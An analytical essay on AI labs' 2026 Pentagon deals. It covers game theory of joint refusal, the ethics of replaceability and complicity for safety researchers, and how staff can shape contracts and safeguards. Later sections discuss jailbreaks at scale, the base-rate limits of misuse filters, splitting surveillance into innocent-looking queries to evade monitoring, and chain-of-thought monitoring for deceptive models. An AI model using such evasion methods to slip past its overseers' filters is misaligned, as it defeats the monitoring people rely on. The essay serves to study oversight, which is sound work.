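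In both cases one company refused while others were willing to sign. The situation is different when two companies would each rather refuse, but neither wants to do so alone.

Suppose companies A and B both dislike any-lawful-use terms, and the Pentagon wants a model from at least one of them. Each has to decide without knowing what the other will do. The business is worth 4 to a company that gets all of it and 2 to a company that shares it. A company that refuses alone loses 3 because the government punishes it. If both refuse, the Pentagon accepts their red lines, which is worth 5 to each, including the business. These numbers are made up to show how the choice works. A's payoff comes first in each pair.

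| | B refuses | B signs |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | 5, 5 | −3, 4 |
| A signs | 4, −3 | 2, 2 |

If A expects B to sign, A does better by signing (2) than by refusing (−3). If A expects B to refuse, A does better by refusing (5) than by signing (4). The same is true for B. So joint refusal and joint signing can both be stable, even though both companies prefer joint refusal. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

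Each company's choice then depends on how likely it thinks the other is to refuse. Let p be the probability, in A's view, that B refuses. Refusing gives A 5p − 3(1 − p) on average, and signing gives 4p + 2(1 − p). Refusing is better only if p is above 5/6, or about 83%. If the government didn't punish a lone refuser, so that the −3 became 0, the threshold would fall to 67%. The designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk therefore gives every other company a reason to sign unless it is nearly certain that its rivals will refuse. That reason has been stronger since September, when an appeals court upheld the designation, as Federal Times reported.

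The result is different if the companies care less about the red lines. Suppose joint refusal is worth only 3 to each. Each company then does better by signing whatever the other does, getting 4 instead of 3 if the other refuses and 2 instead of −3 if the other signs. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sign and get 2, though both would have got 3 by refusing. Talking to each other could solve the companies' problem in a stag hunt, but it isn't enough here because each would gain by breaking its word.

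It isn't clear which game OpenAI and Anthropic were playing in February. On the morning of the 27th, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he shared Anthropic's red lines. He also criticized the Pentagon's threat to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude. Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026) suggested that his stance could complicate any attempt to replace Anthropic. For a few hours joint refusal looked possible. But OpenAI had been negotiating since Wednesday, and sharing a red line did not stop it from signing a contract that expressed that line in much weaker words.

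According to thezvi, OpenAI also believed that antitrust law prevented it from consulting Anthropic about terms, so the two companies never discussed them. Thezvi thinks Altman was sincerely trying to calm the dispute, and Altman has since admitted that the deal was rushed. This account fits a stag hunt in which neither company could be confident that the other would cooperate. It also fits a company that wanted the business and could justify taking it on the grounds that someone else would otherwise.

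Anthropic's choice doesn't fit the table. It refused while the Pentagon was openly negotiating with three rivals, so it can't have been counting on them to refuse too. It must have put a high value on not signing, whatever anyone else did. With the original numbers, that value would have to be more than 5 for refusing alone to beat signing along with everyone else.

Safety researchers can change these numbers. Suppose that signing lowers each company's payoff by 2 because valuable staff would leave. Signing alone is then worth 2 and signing together is worth 0. A now needs to be only 50% confident that B will refuse, down from 83%. The prisoner's dilemma also becomes a stag hunt, with a threshold of 75%. This works best if researchers at both companies object and each company knows about the objections at the other, which is one reason for staff of rival labs to sign the same public letter.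 It does nothing if management learns of the objections only after signing the contract.

### Could Google have built a coalition?

Alex Turner, a research scientist who left Google DeepMind over its April agreement, argues that Google might have formed a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic if it had shown signs of independence earlier. He accepts that xAI would have supplied the Pentagon regardless of what Google did, but thinks a second large company defying the government would have made the rest of the industry bolder.

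A willing supplier such as xAI defeats a joint refusal by the other three companies only if its model is nearly as good as the ones the Pentagon would lose. The usual reply, that the coalition would have achieved nothing with xAI available, leaves out this difference in quality. Suppose the best models are worth 10 to the Pentagon, the red lines would reduce this by 2, and a fallback without red lines is worth 7. The Pentagon should then accept the red lines and get 8. If the fallback is worth 9, it should turn the coalition down.

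The Pentagon might also dislike having red lines at all, largely regardless of which uses they rule out. Thezvi summed up its attitude as "no one tells us what to do". If conceding the principle lowers the value of the coalition's models by another 2, they are worth only 6 to the Pentagon, and it would choose even the weaker fallback.

The companies would know this, so a decent fallback can break up a coalition before the Pentagon has used it. In the two-company game, let q be the chance that the Pentagon gives in to a joint refusal, and suppose that the companies get nothing if it doesn't. Refusing together is then worth 5q to each company. Even a company that is certain that its partner will refuse does better by signing unless 5q is more than 4, which requires q to be above 80%.

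The Pentagon's fallback was poor in late February, at least in the short run. xAI had approval for classified work but no model running there, and the Pentagon was using Claude to fight a war. By September, if Michael is right, soldiers using Maven had switched and were pleased with both ChatGPT and Grok. A coalition would have had its best chance before OpenAI signed on 27 February, and perhaps for some weeks afterwards if OpenAI had been willing to walk away. By the time Google signed, OpenAI had been under contract for two months. A refusal by Google alone would have been little more than a nuisance, leaving the Pentagon with one supplier fewer than it wanted.

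Turner's claim is therefore plausible for February and weak for late April. Even in February, it depended on OpenAI refusing, though OpenAI had its own reasons to sign, and on the government not threatening three companies with compulsion as it had already threatened one. Blacklisting all three would have been much harder than blacklisting one, though, because it would have left the Pentagon with only xAI and whatever else it could get without anyone's permission.

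The Pentagon could get open-weight models without any company agreeing to supply them, because their developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and run on their own computers. The developer then controls no filters and can't see how the military uses the model, and the department's own engineers can train away its refusals. For a researcher who cares about safeguards, this would be worse than OpenAI's contract and probably worse than Google's. This is the best version of the argument that refusing makes things worse, and it doesn't assume that any company is greedy or careless.

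However, open-weight models have usually been some months behind the best closed ones, and many of the strongest are Chinese, which makes them an awkward choice for the American military. Connecting them to classified systems would also take the same slow work. The Pentagon signed agreements in May with Nvidia, which makes chips and also publishes open-weight models, and with Reflection, a startup that turned to building them in 2025. But when Michael described in September what had replaced Claude on Maven, he named ChatGPT and Grok. The department had also made quick access to vendors' newest models a main purchasing criterion, which suggests that being a few months behind matters to it. Open-weight models limit how much a coalition could demand, and if they catch up with closed models, it could demand almost nothing.

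## Does being replaceable remove responsibility?

Suppose a safety researcher at Google knew that if they resigned, someone just as able would take over within a week, and that if Google dropped its contract, the Pentagon would get an equivalent model from OpenAI on the same terms. Leaving would then prevent nothing. To conclude from this that staying is blameless, we also need premise 4 of the replaceability argument, which says that people are responsible only for the difference they make.

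If being replaceable removes responsibility, then at a company where every job has a willing substitute, including the chief executive's, nobody is responsible for anything the company does. This is hard to believe about a company that does something terrible. Defenders of the premise can reply that only results matter, not blame, but that doesn't answer a researcher who wants to know whether staying is wrong.

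### The chemist and his zealous rival

In *A critique of utilitarianism*, the philosopher Bernard Williams (1973) described George, a chemist with small children and poor health who can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. The colleague points out that if George refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and will probably push the research harder.

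In the replaceability formula, r is 1 and h′ is larger than h, so George reduces harm by taking the job. Utilitarians, who judge acts by their effects on everyone's welfare, should therefore tell him to accept. Williams doubted this conclusion. He objected that utilitarianism makes George as responsible for what his rival would do as for what he does himself, which he called negative responsibility. He also thought that utilitarianism left no room for integrity. People build their lives around certain commitments, and George would have to drop his because of what someone else is willing to do.

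Williams accepted that it may sometimes be right to do something terrible to prevent something worse. In his companion case, a traveler called Jim can save nineteen prisoners by shooting one, and if he refuses, soldiers will shoot all twenty. Williams allowed that Jim perhaps should shoot, and denied only that this was obvious. Jim knows exactly whom he would save, and they are begging him to do it, while George can only guess how fast his rival would work. A researcher who knows that their filter will block a particular abuse next month is more like Jim, and one who hopes to be a little more careful than an unknown successor is more like George.

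Integrity doesn't always favor leaving, though. Many safety researchers have organized their careers around preventing an AI catastrophe, and resigning over a contract could mean giving up the commitment that matters most to them. Under Williams's argument, they can't settle the question by saying that someone else would replace them, but they still have to decide which commitment to keep.

Utilitarians usually reply that George is being squeamish. Williams answered that this charge adds no new consideration and merely invites George to look at his feelings as a utilitarian would. His answer is fair but limited, because if the rival's faster research did kill people, George's integrity would be little comfort to their families. Williams also thought that George's refusal was too private to influence anybody. A resignation from a famous lab may influence others, and if it does, even a utilitarian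 has to count that effect.

### Small contributions and willing substitutes

Glover (1975) observed that most people don't take the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will" very seriously. But he thought that anyone who judges acts wholly or mainly by their consequences would find it very hard to answer. He distinguished it from similar-sounding excuses, such as the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. Researchers can easily confuse these two excuses, which need different answers.

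Jonathan Glover answered the claim about small contributions with a story about bandits. A hundred villagers each have a bowl of a hundred beans, and a hundred bandits each steal one villager's lunch. The bandits feel guilty, so the next time each takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, although no villager could notice the harm done by any one bandit. Glover's Principle of Divisibility assigns each bandit a hundredth of the harm to each villager, which adds up to one stolen lunch per bandit, as before.

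A model's usefulness to the military likewise comes from many small improvements. A researcher who made one of them contributed to that usefulness, even if no soldier would notice its absence. The principle doesn't cover harms with an absolute threshold, which occur only once enough people have acted. It also doesn't resolve cases where someone else would do the same harm. If another bandit were waiting to take the same bean, the villager would lose it either way.

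According to lecture notes from Pomona College (2021), Glover feared that if people came to accept such excuses, they would rationalize all sorts of terrible behavior, and the proposed solution was to keep the idea "esoteric", known only to a few. That is no longer possible in AI safety, where people discuss replaceability openly in career advice and on forums. The apology from 80,000 Hours for being slow to correct misuses of the idea suggests that the worry was justified.

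One can also reject Glover's assumption that only effects on others count. Earlier notes from Pomona College (2019) give the example of someone who cares about fairness, who will say that acting unfairly is bad even if it burdens nobody. Suppose twenty researchers turn down military work even though doing so hurts their careers, and one takes it because somebody else would have. That researcher takes advantage of the other twenty, even if the military ends up with the same model it would have had otherwise.

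In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit dealt with substitutes more directly. In one of his examples, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter makes a difference to whether he dies, but Parfit held that both act wrongly because they kill him together. In his view, an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together do harm. To exclude bystanders, he counted only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently.

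Parfit's argument is more convincing about companies than about their employees. Google, OpenAI and xAI all signed, so they are like shooters who have all fired, and none of them can excuse itself by pointing to the others. But the person who would replace a researcher is still an applicant and hasn't done anything yet, so it is odd to say the two belong to a group that does harm together. The argument does apply to a researcher as one of the current staff, if the staff could have stopped the harm by all refusing.

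Parfit's principle also applies to benefits, so people may have a duty to join in acts that together do good, even when one person more or less makes no difference. If safety researchers together make AI less dangerous for everybody, each of them may have a reason to keep working even if they could easily be replaced. So a researcher who accepts Parfit's view still has to decide whether the group does more harm than good.

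Shelly Kagan (2011) thought that consequentialists could deal with many of these cases without judging acts in groups. If enough acts together cause harm, some act must trigger it, and each person's act might be the one that does. The same averaging makes a single resignation matter when a thousand would. Kagan's method is a good answer to "my part is too small", but if a substitute is certain to step in, refusing has no chance of making a difference and the method gives no reason to refuse.

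### Taking part in what others do

Under Christopher Kutz's theory of complicity, people can be morally responsible for contributing to a wrong that others carry out, even if their contribution makes no difference. One of his main examples is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. According to *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, an account of a discussion of his work, 8,000 men flew in 1,000 planes, and many thousands more planned and supported the raid. Each could truthfully have said that he made no difference to the outcome. If responsibility required making a difference, nobody would have been responsible for the deaths.

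Under Kutz's Complicity Principle, people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally take part in it, regardless of how much difference they make. An engineer who installs a model on a classified network and helps officers use it takes part in the military's use of it. It is less clear what a researcher who studies deception in models takes part in. The researcher intends to help build Gemini and knows that Google sells it to the Pentagon, but may wish that Google didn't.

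The principle becomes implausible if the shared project is too broad, because it would then also cover the cooks in Google's cafeterias. David Luban (2021), in *Complicity and Lesser Evils*, notes that Kutz allowed for different responses to different participants, including those who would rather that part of the project didn't happen. But Kutz never dealt with people who join a wrongful enterprise to make it less harmful from within, Luban adds, as many safety researchers say they are doing.

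Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin did deal with them. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2013), which draws partly on experience of emergency medicine in war zones, they argued that knowingly contributing to a wrong is enough for complicity, even if the contributor doesn't share the wrongdoer's purpose. How much blame a contributor deserves depends on four things:

- how bad the wrong is
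- how far the contributor is responsible for their own act, which depends on how freely and knowingly they did it
- how much they contributed, including how close they were to the wrong, whether they helped plan it and whether they could reverse their contribution
- how far they share the wrongdoer's purpose

Suppose the military uses a model for bulk surveillance of Americans. An engineer who adapted it for that purpose contributed a great deal, knew what the work was for and could have refused. A colleague who improved the model's general reliability a year earlier contributed less, and perhaps couldn't have foreseen the use. If the colleague keeps working on the model after learning about the surveillance, that later work is harder to excuse. Researchers without a security clearance may never learn about it, but they know they are working without that information.

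Being replaceable has little bearing on responsibility. It might affect how essential someone's contribution was, but they still contributed. Luban discusses people who defend themselves by saying that someone else would have done the same thing, or worse. He writes that others may or may not forgive them, but "it would be insane to deny causation".

Lepora and Goodin hold that complicity is wrong in itself but may still be the right choice if it is the only way to achieve some greater good. A safety researcher can therefore be complicit and right to stay. A consequentialist will ask what the word "wrong" adds if the advice is the same, but a researcher who sees their contribution as wrong has reason to look for a role that contributes less, and to check every so often whether the good still outweighs the wrong.

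### Staying as the lesser evil

Hannah Arendt distrusted people who said they had stayed to prevent something worse. She wrote *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (Arendt, 1964) after reporting on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who had organized the deportation of Jews to Nazi death camps. Defendants in the postwar trials often said that if they hadn't done it, somebody else could and would have. Arendt accepted this as a description of how bureaucracies work, where any official is a replaceable cog. But a court judges a person, so it then asks why that person became a cog or remained one.

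She had two objections to the lesser-evil argument itself. The first was that "those who choose the lesser evil forget very quickly that they chose evil". The Nazi persecution of the Jews advanced in small steps, and people accepted each one because refusing would supposedly have made things worse. The second was that adults who obey a government in fact support it, since it couldn't function if enough of them withdrew.

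An American AI lab in 2026 is very different from Nazi Germany, and Arendt herself said that most of her argument applied to totalitarian states. Researchers can criticize their government, vote against it and resign without danger. Luban, who used the same history to think about government lawyers today, insisted that he was not claiming moral equivalence. But the choice between staying to limit harm and refusing to take part has the same structure in both cases.

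Luban tested Arendt's view on two lawyers who stayed in their posts under Hitler. Bernhard Lösener helped draft the Nuremberg Laws, which stripped Jews of citizenship, and fought to narrow who counted as Jewish. He said this saved more than 100,000 people, according to the legal site Jotwell's review of Luban's article. Helmuth James von Moltke advised military intelligence on international law and pressed the army not to shoot hostages and prisoners. The Nazis executed him. Luban concluded that Arendt was too strict, because both men prevented real harm and neither lost his moral judgment.

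However, Luban defends staying only under certain conditions. The person has to keep trying to do some good or prevent some specific harm, so his defense doesn't cover people who stay silent to save their influence for later. The person also needs room to act, which usually requires allies. Once that room is gone, Luban agrees with Arendt that it is time to leave.

His doubts about Lösener apply equally to safety researchers. Lösener claimed that a Nazi zealot would have replaced him, but his superior was partly on his side and might have picked someone else. He also described the battles he won without accounting for the rest of his ten years in the job. A researcher who makes the same argument should weigh the safeguards they improved against everything else they did that year, including the work that made the model more useful to the military.

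Two cases can't show how often people keep their judgment, and Luban acknowledges he picked unusual men. The review on Jotwell suggests that the danger of self-deception may be greater in ordinary times, because excuses come more easily when the stakes are lower. That is plausible for a well-paid job at a lab where the terms loosen a little with each contract. But a researcher there can raise objections that would have put a German official in prison, so staying has a better chance of doing some good.

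### Is there a wrong to be complicit in?

On all of these accounts, the researcher is complicit only if the military does something wrong. If it doesn't, the researcher needs no excuse for contributing, even if the contribution is large.

The democratic argument is that elected governments are entitled to decide how to use military technology within the law. Rob Wiblin (2026), of 80,000 Hours, sided with Anthropic but thought Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, had made the best case against it. Luckey asked, "Should our military be regulated by our elected leaders, or corporate executives?" He argued that even a ban on targeting innocent civilians requires someone to decide who is a civilian and what counts as targeting. A contract that gives the supplier a say in those decisions lets an unelected company help make military policy.

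This argument has considerable merit. Most people don't consider citizens wrongdoers for paying taxes that fund wars they voted against. A company's moral views could also be worse than the government's. Staff who welcome Anthropic's red lines might feel differently about a supplier that refused to help defend an ally because its owner admired the invader.

Democracies may also need these systems. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has defended working with governments, arguing that the world has become more dangerous and that nobody can take the survival of democratic values for granted. If an authoritarian state gets better military AI first, people in the countries it threatens will suffer because engineers in California had moral objections to the work. An unreliable model in a war also endangers soldiers and civilians, so on this view safety researchers could have a duty to help,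 and those who leave would have to justify leaving.

Wiblin replied that believing in democracy doesn't oblige anyone to do whatever the government wants. Electing a government doesn't give it a right to every citizen's labor, and democracy includes the freedom to refuse. This argument defends the right to resign, but it doesn't show that anyone ought to. Wiblin also cited a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support AI companies restricting military use as to say the military should use the tools however it wants. Luckey could answer that Congress exists to turn such opinions into law.

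The democratic argument is weaker for domestic surveillance than for war. A government's authority depends on voters being able to remove it, and mass surveillance can help it avoid removal. After OpenAI signed its contract, one of its researchers wrote on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, that an elected government going to war against his wishes was very different from one using his system to undermine democracy and stay in power. A researcher who accepts the government's authority over war therefore still has a reason to object to any-lawful-use terms, because the law permits a lot of surveillance.

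Voting also gives no say to people in other countries, who are the most likely to die in an American war. International law protects them to some extent, but under an any-lawful-use clause the executive branch is normally the first to judge what is lawful. A researcher can respect American democracy and still think it has no authority to permit certain things abroad.

### The 2018 pledge

Some people at Google have made a more specific commitment. In 2018, more than 5,000 people signed a pledge not to take part in developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons, and not to support anyone else who did. These were defined as weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. The signers included Hassabis, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean and Google DeepMind as an organization. Google's April 2026 agreement with the Pentagon says that the company's AI should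 not be used for such weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no veto over lawful operations.

Turner, who campaigned inside Google against the deal, argues that signers who remain there have three honest options: explain publicly how staying fits the pledge, say that they no longer stand by it and why, or quit.

The replaceability argument doesn't release the signers from their promise, which was about their own conduct, not about how many weapons would exist. Someone who has promised not to lie can't excuse a lie by saying that a colleague would have told it. The signers also knew in 2018 that other people were willing to build these weapons, which is why they called for laws against them as well.

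It is less certain whether they have broken the promise. Turner thinks they are building the best AI they can for a military that wants autonomous weapons, at a company that has given up its power to forbid that use, and that not knowing the details is no excuse. But the pledge doesn't cover software that suggests targets to an officer who then decides. The OpenAI researcher on LessWrong also thought large models in data centers were poorly suited to autonomous drones, which have to keep working when an enemy jams their connection. A model could still help engineers design such a drone or write its software, and the pledge covers development as well as use.

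Signers may also have changed their minds. A promise made in 2018 can become somewhat less binding if the world becomes much more dangerous. But this promise was public, and each signature encouraged others to sign and to trust the signers. Signers who no longer accept the pledge owe the people they encouraged at least a statement saying so. Turner adds that if they silently ignore it, nobody has much reason to believe their next commitment about AI safety.

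So Turner is right to demand an explanation from signers, but the pledge alone doesn't show that they must leave. A signer could give one in a paragraph, saying which uses they think the pledge covers and what Google would have to do before they resigned. For researchers who never signed, the question is still how much they contribute to a wrong, if there is one.

### Should alignment researchers quit?

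A commenter from outside the United States gave the OpenAI researcher a much broader reason to leave. Alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, was supposed to benefit all of humanity. The commenter argued that in practice it aligns AI to its owners, which makes companies and governments more powerful relative to everyone else, and that the people doing it should quit.

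Part of this argument is about how labs respond to safety research. If a lab tolerates a fixed amount of risk to itself, a new safety technique lets it move faster. Suppose each unit of speed creates 2 units of risk for the lab and 1 for outsiders, such as lost jobs or concentrated power. At a speed of 1, the total risk is 3. A technique halves the lab's own risk per unit of speed. If the lab doubles its speed, its own risk is still 2, but the outsiders' risk rises from 1 to 2 and the total rises to 4. If the lab speeds up by less than half, the total risk falls. The commenter's argument therefore depends on how strongly labs react and on whether the technique also protects outsiders.

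Another user replied that the technical problem of alignment is mostly separate from the question of whom the AI is aligned to, and that solving the first is valuable even if the second goes badly. The two are different, but that doesn't settle what a researcher is responsible for. George could have made the same argument about chemistry and war. On Lepora and Goodin's account, a researcher who can foresee that a government will use their technique to do harm knowingly contributes to that harm, whatever problem they were trying to solve.

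The reply is more persuasive as a claim about the stakes. If nobody learns to control very capable AI, it could harm everyone, including people with no influence over any government. To conclude that alignment researchers should quit, the commenter has to believe either that labs would slow down without them or that concentrated power is the greater danger.

The kind of alignment work also matters. Someone who develops ways to catch models deceiving their users can reasonably say that almost everyone benefits. That claim is harder to make for research that mainly makes a model obey its operator, especially at Google, which has agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks. A third participant in the exchange preferred training AI to act on good values over training it to follow any order. A model trained that way might refuse some lawful requests, and the Pentagon has been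 trying to rule out such refusals.

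## How insiders can shape the terms and safeguards

A safety researcher who stays at a lab has five main ways to affect a military deployment. They can press for better contract wording, limit where the model runs, build refusals and monitoring into the safety stack, get a security clearance and work alongside the customer, or help the company review deals before it signs them. Somebody can overrule them in each case, and it is often hard to tell afterwards whether they achieved anything.

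OpenAI has published more about its safeguards than Google has. It says several layers protect its red lines: the contract, a cloud-only deployment, a safety stack it runs itself, and staff with security clearances. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, defended the deal in a personal post from early March, *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026). He would have preferred his company to stay out of weapons and spying, but he thought critics were paying too much attention to the contract's wording. In his view, it mattered more that OpenAI and the Pentagon understood the limits in the same way, and the deal should be judged mainly by the safeguards OpenAI went on to build.

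### Contract wording

Lawyers and executives negotiate the contracts, but they may not realize what a model can do with data that a clause doesn't restrict. Barak mentioned recent research in which language models identified people in supposedly anonymous data on a large scale. OpenAI's contract restricts the use of "personal or identifiable information" bought from companies. If that phrase doesn't cover anonymized records, the military could use the model to identify the people in them. A researcher who explains this before the company signs may get the definition changed.

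OpenAI added the wording on purchased data in March, after the public backlash described in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Under the new terms, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws". Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law, wrote in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that the reference to applicable laws left the Pentagon to decide what the ban covers, because the Pentagon is the first to interpret those laws. She also thought that the word "intentionally" might exclude from the ban information about Americans that turns up as a by-product.

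Suppose an analyst asks the model to use a broker's location data to find everyone who met a foreign suspect, and the model returns a list that includes 200 Americans. The analyst was investigating the suspect, so a government lawyer could argue that nobody intentionally surveilled the Americans. Tillipman suggested defining domestic surveillance to cover foreseeable by-products. Safety researchers are well placed to say which by-products are foreseeable.

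OpenAI and its critics also disagreed about what the Pentagon thinks the law allows. OpenAI wrote that the department considers mass domestic surveillance illegal. Tech Policy Press inferred the opposite from the dispute with Anthropic: if the Pentagon wanted only lawful uses but rejected a ban on mass surveillance, it presumably thinks some mass surveillance is lawful. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* supports that reading. The Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the department, told Congress in 2021 that it buys Americans' phone location data in bulk and doesn't think it needs a warrant.

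Before the March amendment, Barak said the contract didn't permit this kind of analysis. When asked which clause ruled it out, he couldn't name one, according to Transformer, and said the legal and policy teams would provide details. Most researchers would have had to rely on the lawyers too. But a researcher who vouches for terms they haven't checked lends the company their reputation without influencing anything. One reader asked Barak whether he had read the whole contract, a reasonable question because later clauses often weaken earlier ones.

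OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. Tillipman was doubtful. Under the standard federal rules, a contractor in a dispute usually has to keep working and claim money afterwards. Those rules don't apply to "other transactions", a flexible kind of agreement that the Pentagon often uses for prototypes. Under these agreements, a company has only the rights it negotiated. OpenAI didn't say which kind of contract it had signed. An other transaction seems more likely because the February agreement built on a 2025 prototype deal, but that doesn't show what rights OpenAI negotiated.

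Even if a lab had a clear right to terminate its contract, it could use that right only after the misuse, and the government might not accept the termination. Tillipman cited a Washington Post report that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude during the Iran war, the administration would have used its legal powers to keep the model until it had a replacement.

Barak's critics on LessWrong asked whether OpenAI would terminate its contract if it had a 50% or even 20% chance of losing in court and might then owe enormous damages. He replied that a court case was highly unlikely, and that if the government did attempt mass surveillance, a case would be a good way to expose it. That is true, but OpenAI would first have to find out about the surveillance.

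Google's reported terms are weaker. The contract language reported by The Information and quoted in eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* says the system "should not be used for" mass surveillance within the United States or for autonomous weapons. In a contract, "should not" usually expresses a wish rather than the obligation that "shall not" creates. The clause ends with "without appropriate human oversight and control". If those words apply to surveillance as well as weapons, mass surveillance with a human supervisor would be acceptable. Google also has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Turner, who was still working at Google, called the limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions" in a post that Fortune (2026) quoted.

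If an OpenAI researcher discovered mass surveillance of Americans, the company could at least argue that the Pentagon had broken its contract, whereas a Google researcher might find that the Pentagon had only disregarded a recommendation.

Outsiders can't check how much either company's staff improved the wording. OpenAI published only excerpts, and when The Intercept (2026) asked for specific contract language in March, a spokesperson sent links to earlier statements by Altman.

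### Where the model runs

OpenAI's agreement allows the military to use its models only through the cloud, not on equipment in the field, such as a drone's own computer ("edge" deployment). OpenAI argues that this makes fully autonomous weapons impossible under the contract, because they would need a model on board. Cloud hosting also lets the company keep updating its filters.

Researchers can influence whether the company hands over a copy of the model by explaining which safeguards would stop working if it did. They would also have a decent chance of noticing a move to edge deployment, since putting a large model on new hardware takes many engineers. Executives could still agree to such a move in a later contract.

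However, the restriction mainly prevents something that was unlikely anyway. Barak didn't think steering a drone with a large cloud-based model had ever been realistic. Cloud hosting doesn't prevent surveillance, because surveillance data is analyzed in data centers. The military could also use a cloud model to suggest targets to an officer. Barak thought OpenAI's models might eventually be used for this, and that OpenAI would first have to test their safety and reliability very extensively. A researcher worried about targeting would therefore do better to work on those tests than on where the model runs.

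The military can also get a model through another company, as it did when it used Claude inside Palantir's Maven software. Tillipman points out that the developer's contract with that company may then determine what the military can do with the model. A researcher could help win a strong clause in the Pentagon contract that doesn't apply to the most important use.

Less is public about where Gemini runs. Turner guesses that Google supplies servers inside the government's secure network, with no connection back to the company. If so, Google's staff couldn't watch for misuse or monitor the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, which is one of the best places to look for signs of deception. Turner expects that by default the military won't have people trained to do this. A model with harmful goals of its own would then be harder to catch and could do a lot of damage.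 This risk doesn't depend on the Pentagon's intentions, so researchers who fully support military work have just as much reason to worry about it.

### The safety stack

Safety researchers have the most direct influence over the safety stack because they build it. Barak argued that the stack could prevent mass surveillance without being perfect. The government would have to use jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do something it was trained to refuse) on a huge scale without OpenAI noticing. If each attempt had only a one in a thousand chance of raising an alarm, 10,000 attempts would almost certainly raise at least one.

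Transformer argued that the Pentagon would have little trouble getting past the guardrails, since the UK's AI Security Institute had reported finding universal jailbreaks for every system it tested. Barak's argument still holds if OpenAI can detect jailbreaks that it can't block. But one of his critics made the better objection that surveillance might not need a jailbreak, because each query could look like ordinary data analysis.

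Suppose the military sends a million queries a day, and 10,000 of them belong to a surveillance program. A filter flags 2% of the surveillance queries and 1% of the rest. That produces 200 correct flags and 9,900 false ones, so only about one flag in fifty is correct. Even a correctly flagged query looks like routine work to the reviewer who opens it.

The critic accepted that OpenAI might detect surveillance from large-scale patterns. In the example, if all the queries were legitimate, the filter would flag about 10,000 a day. The surveillance adds 100 flags a day, which is no more than the usual daily variation. Over 30 days it adds 3,000, more than five times the random variation for that period. But to detect this increase, OpenAI would have to know very precisely how often legitimate military work sets off the filter. If the true rate were 1.01% instead of 1%, legitimate work would also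 add about 3,000 flags over the 30 days. OpenAI has never had a military customer on this scale, so it has no reliable estimate of that rate.

Barak's critics also expected the classified system to run with zero data retention, so OpenAI wouldn't store the queries. OpenAI might still be able to count flags, but nobody could later read the queries that triggered them.

Barak agreed that these were real problems, but said OpenAI already faced them in its work on biological and cyber risks. In cybersecurity, for example, it is also hard to tell malicious requests from legitimate ones. He conceded that surveillance would require different methods, but thought OpenAI could follow the same general process of measuring the risk, building safeguards and testing them. He was also glad that the deal excluded the Pentagon's intelligence agencies for now, because surveillance might be harder to distinguish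 from their normal work. The critic asked him how likely OpenAI would be to stop lawful mass surveillance if the Pentagon was acting in bad faith, and thought even 50% would be optimistic.

Barak's case is fairly strong if the Pentagon as a whole intends to respect the limits, and the safeguards only have to catch a careless analyst or a unit that ignores its orders. It is much weaker if the Pentagon itself wants to do the surveillance, because its staff could learn what the filters flag and spread the work over many innocent-looking queries.

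The Pentagon might also object to a safeguard that works as intended. Tillipman asked whether the all-lawful-use clause or OpenAI's discretion over its safety stack would take precedence if the stack blocked a lawful use. The published excerpts don't answer that question. In his January memo, Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads this as covering refusals and filters as well as contract terms.

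Altman seemed to think that OpenAI's models would have to be good enough for the Pentagon to put up with the safeguards. He told staff that he hoped the government would want to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. So a researcher who adds a strict filter may make the Pentagon less willing to tolerate other safeguards, and managers have a commercial reason to overrule that researcher.

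Google has reportedly agreed to adjust its filters when the government asks, so a researcher there could spend months building a filter and then have to help loosen it. Some changes would be harmless, such as letting an army medic ask about nerve agents. But a researcher who thought a change was dangerous would have to persuade Google to resist a kind of request it had already agreed to help with.

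### The "minimal refusal rates" document

In September, a dispute over an OpenAI document revealed a little about how the Pentagon negotiates over model refusals. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) drew on contract papers the news site obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. One of them, P00003, updated OpenAI's 2025 contract and listed work on "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defined as models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which OpenAI and the government both signed on 6 February, indicated that OpenAI had agreed to a version of P00003 that day.

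OpenAI denied ever agreeing to that language. Its spokesman said the document appeared to be an earlier draft from the department, and that the department had removed the phrase after OpenAI rejected it. However, The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft.

The government's account changed several times:

- A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed contract.
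- Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said that the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.
- Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, suggested that it might be a draft but said he wasn't sure. He promised a full explanation and then stopped replying.
- Days later, the lawyer said that it wasn't the final version and that the correct one would follow, without giving a date.
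- A Pentagon spokesman then said that the phrase was not in "any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

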